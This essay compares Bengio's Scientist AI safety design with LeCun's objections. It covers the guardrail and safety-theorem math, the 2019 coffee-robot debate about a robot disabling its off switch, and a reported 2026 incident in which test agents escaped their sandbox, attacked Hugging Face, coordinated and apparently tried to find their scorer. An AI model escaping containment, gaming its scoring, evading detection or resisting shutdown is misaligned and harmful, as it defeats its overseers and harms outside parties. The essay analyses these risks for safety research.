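An answer about explosives that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3% has a $\Delta$ of 1.12, while an answer that raises it from 50% to 52% has a $\Delta$ of only 0.08. With $\alpha=0.5$, the guardrail withholds the first answer and releases the second, although both add two percentage points. It also releases the answer about the flat Earth, because that answer hardly affects the chance of harm.

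Answers that each look harmless can together make harm much more likely. A hundred answers with a $\Delta$ of 0.1 would all pass, but if their effects added, they would raise a 0.01% chance of harm to about 69%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore separately assume that a guardrail using the ideal posterior keeps the total increase below a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$. They also assume that silence is safe, which it might not be for a system that answers emergency calls.

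### The safety theorem

Real training stops short of the ideal posterior, so it could produce a dangerous predictor even if the ideal posterior is safe behind this guardrail. The theorem concerns the chance that this happens. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues measure this risk with the posterior $P_n$, so the theorem doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

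They group all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. For every training step $t$, the theorem states that

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous})\leq C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The left side is the probability that the predictor at step $t$ is dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If the share is one in a trillion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If the share is one in a thousand, the same multiplier gives a bound of 1, which every probability satisfies.

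The proof only adds up the bands, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether both numbers are small. It isn't enough for dangerous predictors to be rare among random networks. Networks that can translate French are also extremely rare, and training finds them because the loss rewards progress towards good French. Bengio and colleagues argue that consequence-invariant training has no comparable signal leading towards harm, so if training did concentrate on dangerous predictors, it would be by accident.

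They expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction $10^{-20000}$ of them would make all 10,000 errors.

An appendix replaces this with a geometric argument that represents a predictor's errors as a vector with one dimension for each question. If the vector points in a random direction in a million dimensions, and 10,000 of them matter for the harm, then on average 1% of its squared length lies in those 10,000. By the paper's bound, the chance that 2% or more lies there is at most about $10^{-850}$.

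But errors in neural networks are neither independent nor random in direction. If one predictor in a million couldn't recognize the kind of manipulation the chatbot used, and so misjudged all 10,000 replies, the share would be at least $10^{-6}$. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't assume independence, and that the geometric argument can fail when harmful errors hardly affect the loss. Since networks often repeat a mistake across similar inputs, this is probably the weakest part of the case.

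The claim that dangerous predictors are rare is also hard to test. Researchers could refute it by finding many of them in a narrow loss band, but finding none would not prove it. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so generating them is not enough to measure the share of dangerous predictors in the low-loss bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics.

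A simpler result holds however large $C_{\text{bad}}$ is. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior and becomes as safe as that posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But this result describes the limit of training, not the imperfect predictor that someone would deploy.

Neither result covers misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also leave out attacks through malicious questions and interactions among several predictors.

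A network might also contain beliefs that it can't express in statements, or a hidden process that pursues a goal. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a process would either show up in the explanations or have to keep making coordinated errors, which they have argued are rare. They accept that this argument only partly solves the problem.

### What LawZero has trained

The 2026 paper reports no trained predictor, and it gives a list of requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. In late 2026, LawZero's list of its research included an overview of the design for general readers and the 2025 paper on the risks of agents, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. The one experimental study on the list tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When researchers altered a model's internal activity for one sentence, the model could identify which sentence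 it was, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether models can notice signs of training, but it doesn't show whether the Scientist AI design works.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two planned experiments. The first would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. The second would continue training an existing model with the new objective and contextualized data, and measure how deception changes during training. The second would be cheaper and produce a more capable system, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply because it requires training from scratch.

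Most of the openly available models the researchers tried scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that the developers had trained these models too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in scores after training with his objective would therefore be weak evidence that the objective itself makes models less capable.

Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model because it reasons in explicit steps and looks for causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in a better method. Bengio replied that competition leaves companies little attention for a different approach and that he had not yet published the mathematics. These reasons may explain the companies' lack of interest, but only experiments can show whether the Scientist AI would be more capable.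 LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the Scientist AI's core components at scale.

The closest evidence so far comes from Tice and colleagues, who changed how small models behaved by changing the discussion of AI in their pretraining text. Their experiment supports Bengio's interest in training data more than his remedy of separating claims from facts, which they didn't test.

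### LeCun's objections to the predictor

The predictor answers with a single number, which leaves little room for the compounding errors that LeCun expects in long texts. The explainer still writes chains of statements, which can go wrong, but the predictor checks each statement, and averaging over explanations limits the damage from one bad one. If 19 explanations lead to an answer of 90% and one flawed explanation leads to 10%, the average is 86%. Averaging would not remove a mistake that all 20 explanations share.

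This division of labour also partly achieves the search LeCun wants, in which one component proposes solutions and another checks them. But the software averages over several explanations instead of looking for the best one, and it works with sentences rather than in the continuous space LeCun prefers.

Bengio's design does better on foresight. The predictor has to model the causes behind what people write and answer questions about what would happen if someone took a particular action. An ordinary language model may learn to answer such questions, but next-token training doesn't require it to.

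LeCun's main remaining objection would be to the predictor's reliance on language. The predictor can learn from scientific measurements as well as text, but it handles everything as statements. It is easy to state that a wet cup is slippery, but much harder to describe how a robot's fingers should adjust as the cup begins to slide. V-JEPA 2 learned about movement from video, without putting it into words. Bengio considers the method's similarity to pretraining an advantage, but that would not reassure LeCun, who thinks text is the wrong source for learning about the physical world.

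The explainer's statements are abstract in a way LeCun might like. "The society's members distrust official sources" leaves out the exact wording of their posts, much as a JEPA leaves out unpredictable details of a video. But Bengio keeps these abstractions in language for safety, so that people can read them and ask about them. If LawZero replaced the statements with lists of numbers, the system might handle video better, but it would be much harder to find out what the system represented as true.

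### From predictor to agent

A predictor that estimates the effects of actions can also help choose them. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The scaffold compares these estimates with fixed limits before allowing the installation.

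Bengio wants to go further and build an agent from the same network. For each possible action, he told 80,000 Hours, one can ask how likely it is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. In the simplest version, the agent would choose

$$a^*=\arg\max_a Q(G\text{ and not }H\mid c,\text{take action }a),$$

where $G$ is the user's goal. Suppose that it has to free disk space. Deleting the backups has a 99% chance of freeing enough and a 90% chance of causing harm, while deleting old logs has a 90% chance of freeing enough and a 1% chance of causing harm. If success and harm are independent, the backups score about 0.10 and the logs about 0.89, so the agent deletes the logs.

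This system chooses actions for their effects, so it is an agent even if the predictor inside it has no goals. It too could gain from disabling its off switch. The definition of harm would have to include disabling the switch, and the predictor would have to recognise every way of doing it.

Bengio says the agent can learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next, without trial and error of its own. He compares this to model-based reinforcement learning, which also uses past experience to predict the results of actions. He believes the same kind of mathematics can guarantee the agent's safety, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover the agent, and he expects the full version to take years.

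LeCun's planner also predicts the results of possible actions and weighs the task against harm. But its harm estimate comes from guardrail costs that designers write or train separately, and it searches for the plan with the lowest cost, which may be one that the guardrails wrongly rate as safe. Bengio's harm estimate comes from the predictor itself, so designers can describe a harm in words, and a dangerous reading of an ambiguous description raises the estimated risk. He would also train the choice of actions and the harm estimate in one network, and avoid optimising actions heavily where the harm estimate is uncertain. This would help with the one harmful plan in a hundred that a harm estimator misses, if the network is uncertain about that plan. If the network rates the plan as safe with high confidence, the agent may still choose it.

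## What LeCun and Bengio have said to each other and about the same incident

LeCun has publicly rejected the idea behind the Scientist AI. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he called his own recommendation "the exact opposite of Yoshua's", but wrote that they agree LLMs are unsafe. Five years earlier, the two had jointly described what neural networks lacked.

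### Common ground in 2021

In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton expected larger networks and more data to improve AI a lot, but they listed faults they thought scale alone could not fix. Supervised learning needed too many labelled examples, and reinforcement learning too many trials. Neural networks coped worse than people when conditions changed. They did best at things people do without effort, such as recognising objects, while their use for tasks that take a deliberate series of steps was "still in its infancy".

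The three researchers had already described parts of both men's current programmes. They said that representing all the ways a video might continue was an essentially unsolved problem. They suggested using a function that scores how well a proposed continuation fits, which is the energy-based approach LeCun favours. They also asked how networks could learn what causes what, which Bengio now wants the Scientist AI to do when it explains its data.

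But they were writing about ability, not about goals a system might acquire. They criticized deep learning in general, including image recognition, and counted predicting missing words among its successes. Some of the list is also out of date. DeepSeek-R1 solves competition problems through long written reasoning, which is a deliberate series of steps. The 2021 paper is therefore weak evidence that the two men share an objection to today's LLMs.

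### The coffee robot

They had already disagreed about goals in 2019, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece arguing that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long Facebook argument that followed.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, but the robot can press a button to disable her. As with the agent that earned points for sorting files, the best policy is to remove the threat of shutdown, even though nobody gave the robot the goal of surviving.

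Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and LeCun gave five:

- The robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
- Its makers could add terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour.
- Any machine has physical weaknesses that people could attack.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

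A penalty for pressing the button would be easy to write, but the robot could lock her out of the kitchen instead. Zador unintentionally gave a similar example when he pointed out that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

LeCun would fix the locked door by adding a penalty for locking it to the robot's objective. But the robot would judge this change by its present objective. The penalty would make the robot less likely to deliver the coffee, so a robot that foresaw the change would gain by preventing it. LeCun's first answer works for a single cup of coffee, but not for a job that never ends, like the daily file-sorting.

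Bengio, acting partly as a moderator, summarized the dispute as being about whether people can solve value misalignment, the gap between a machine's objective and what people want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving it, while Russell was not. Bengio thought it reasonable to expect success, but not certain. He worried more than LeCun did about what people might do, and asked how anyone could guarantee that no one would unleash a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed.

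Their most technical exchange began when Bengio said that future systems might be clever enough to foil attempts to give them safe objectives. LeCun replied that equally powerful AI systems could set those objectives. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which judges whether images made by another network look real. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network optimised against a fixed judge ends up producing only one kind of output. He preferred Russell's idea that an AI system should estimate its own uncertainty and avoid actions that might hurt people.

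Their disagreement today is similar. LeCun still relies on an objective that includes safeguards, and Bengio still worries that a strong optimiser will find the mistakes in them.

Near the end of the thread, LeCun listed points he thought everyone might accept. He said nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so when harm appears. He also said people should be able to teach a machine small corrections, much as they teach children. Bengio agreed but warned that as systems grow more powerful, they get better at exploiting a flawed objective and do more damage, and that people might then have little time to react.

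The thread was about objectives that people write down. LeCun told Russell that the AI systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then carried out their tasks "with no regards to the objective", so they had no way to deviate by themselves. Bengio didn't challenge this at the time, but it conflicts with his later theory of implicit agency, in which training can leave a system with goals nobody wrote.

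### The Munk Debate

In a public Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Bengio worried that people might build machines smarter than themselves before knowing how to control them. LeCun answered that engineers would design such machines to be controllable and make them safer step by step, as they had done with earlier technologies.

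Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he published the same month, broke his case into claims that a critic can dispute one at a time. One route to catastrophe needs three things: sufficiently powerful AI becomes possible ($A$), someone on Earth makes such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned ($C$), and existing defences fail (the opposite of $D$). If each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, the chance of catastrophe by this route is

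$$P_A\times P_C\times(1-P_D).$$

For example, it is 5% if $P_A=0.5$, $P_C=0.2$ and $P_D=0.5$. LeCun's remarks about stupid designers are an argument for a low $P_C$, and his idea of a machine that fights other machines is one for a high $P_D$.

A low $P_C$ is hard to defend because of the words "someone on Earth." If 100 developers each independently have a 1% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. LeCun uses the same formula for compounding errors, with tokens in place of developers. His best reply is that the developers' mistakes wouldn't be independent because engineers copy one another's safety measures, though they can also copy a flawed one.

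The argument resumed on Facebook in October 2023. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*, this round began when LeCun asked experts who doubt that AI threatens human extinction to speak up.

### Opposite advice about goals

LeCun wrote his February 2026 post in response to a talk in Delhi. According to LeCun's summary, Bengio said in the talk that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. LeCun disagreed "with the whole premise", because he thinks a system without an objective can't do anything useful. He would build systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, with guardrails they must obey. He thinks LLMs are unsafe because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" who wrote their training text.

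That diagnosis is closer to Bengio's view than the advice is, because both men blame the imitation of people. When a base model continues an embezzler's computer session and writes the command that deletes the accounts, LeCun can argue that the system has no objective of its own that would rule the command out, and Bengio can argue that the output serves the embezzler's goal. Both would expect the same command, but they disagree about whether imitation leaves a system with too few goals or with the wrong ones, and so about whether an explicit goal would fix the problem.

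LeCun claims that every useful system needs an objective, but "objective" could mean either a training objective or a preferred state of the world. A weather model is trained to reduce its errors on past weather, but it doesn't prefer sunshine to rain. If LeCun means a training objective, the Scientist AI has one too, so his claim doesn't count against it. If he means a preferred state of the world, weather models show that a system can be useful without one.

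LeCun's argument is stronger when applied to agents, which have to prefer some outcomes in order to choose an action. But Bengio accepts this, since he plans to build an agent from his predictor. When Wiblin asked whether the lack of agency was central to the Scientist AI, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his presentations had focused on predictors without goals and that he could have communicated the idea better. So LeCun criticizes the predictor in his post but overlooks the agent Bengio plans to build from it.

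They still disagree about guardrails. LeCun says his kind of system would have to obey them "by construction". Bengio, who wasn't speaking about LeCun, told Wiblin that if developers train an agent and its guardrail separately, a much smarter agent can find actions that the guardrail misjudges. He made the same point about biased judges in 2019. He has also become less willing to accept a small risk. In 2019 he presented the refusal to settle for 99.9% as Russell's position, but he told Wiblin that he finds even a 1% chance of something "really, really bad" unacceptable.

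LeCun considers LLMs unsafe, but he doesn't fear them as Bengio does. In a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, he argued that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they can't really plan (The Decoder). In a talk covered by Brown University (2026), he again criticised the rush to build agents that don't understand how their actions affect the world. LeCun's concern, then, is that LLM agents are dangerous because they are incompetent, whereas Bengio fears agents that competently pursue the wrong goal.

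### The Hugging Face break-in

LeCun and Bengio have both commented on a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff hadn't directed this and didn't know about it for several days. In August, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test scored them.

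LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

Bengio called the break-in a wake-up call. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* quotes his July LinkedIn post, in which he said AI agents are willing to cheat and deceive in pursuit of unintended goals, as controlled tests had shown for months. In September, Bengio wrote that agents in that summer's incidents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified", which almost directly contradicts LeCun.

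Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected to Bengio's July post. She argued that a system has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests its developers chose, so deceptive behaviour is evidence about the developers' precautions, not about the system having a will of its own. Her objection is stronger as an argument about who is responsible than as an account of what happened, because Bengio's theory doesn't need a will independent of training. He thinks the incentives in training produce the unintended goals.

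### Which explanation fits the facts

LeCun is probably right that better containment would have prevented the break-in. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that, according to analysts, OpenAI had not fully isolated the test environment. With complete isolation, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever their goals. Incomplete isolation explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they then attacked another company.

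LeCun's other claim depends on what "asked" means. It is literally correct if the agents were told to get the highest score by any means, but false if they were told to stay inside the test environment. The news reports describe the test only in outline, so they don't settle this. In either case, the testers clearly didn't want the agents to attack Hugging Face. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, takes a position between LeCun's and Bengio's. He thinks the system was following instructions and set no high-level goal of its own, but was trying to cheat on a test.

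METR's judgment about motive fits Bengio's account of reward better than his account of imitation. Training on rewards could teach a model to look for whatever determines its score, as in reward hacking. A drive to survive, learned by imitating humans, would more naturally lead agents to copy themselves or avoid shutdown. But the task itself could also give a model an interest in how it is scored, just as a student told to do well in an exam may want to see the marking scheme without any deeper urge to collect marks.

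To tell these explanations apart, researchers could repeat the test in a properly isolated copy and tell some agents that nobody will score them. If those agents still looked for the scorer, the instructions couldn't be the whole explanation. Researchers could also test a copy of the model saved before its reward training, though it might be too weak an agent for a fair comparison. The incident itself allows neither comparison because it happened under only one set of conditions.

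Concealment would be strong evidence against LeCun's reading, since an agent that is only doing what it was asked has little reason to hide its actions. Bengio writes that agents in the recent incidents tried to evade detection, but he is describing several incidents together, so one would need to check whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so.

The number of agents involved is harder to interpret. Bengio and his co-authors expect serious harm to require many outputs that work together, and 700 cooperating agents clearly fit that description. But the agents may not all have started with the same goal. METR found that they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated. Messages from a few agents could have influenced the rest, just as one resistant reply to the shutdown notice made another more likely. About 500 agents didn't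 join, and comparing what the two groups had read before the attack would be a good way to test whether messages had this effect.

The break-in is also some evidence against LeCun's view that LLMs can't plan. A long operation against a real company takes some ability to pursue a goal over many steps, even if the agents relied more on trial and error than on foresight.

The incident also bears on the 2019 debate, in which LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build one. By his own account, one of the leading AI companies has since built "horribly designed" sandboxes, and Marcus notes that OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards for the test. LeCun's criticism of the engineers therefore supports Bengio's old worry that people will make such mistakes.

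The incident gave more support to LeCun's idea of defensive machines. Marcus reports that Hugging Face's security team detected the break-in with the help of its own AI agents. The attackers were already inside by then, but detecting them still limited the damage.

LeCun had also said that people must correct an objective when bad effects appear, and Bengio had feared that powerful systems would leave too little time to do so. There may have been enough time in this case, since researchers say warning signs appeared two months before the break-in, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs of unauthorised behaviour.
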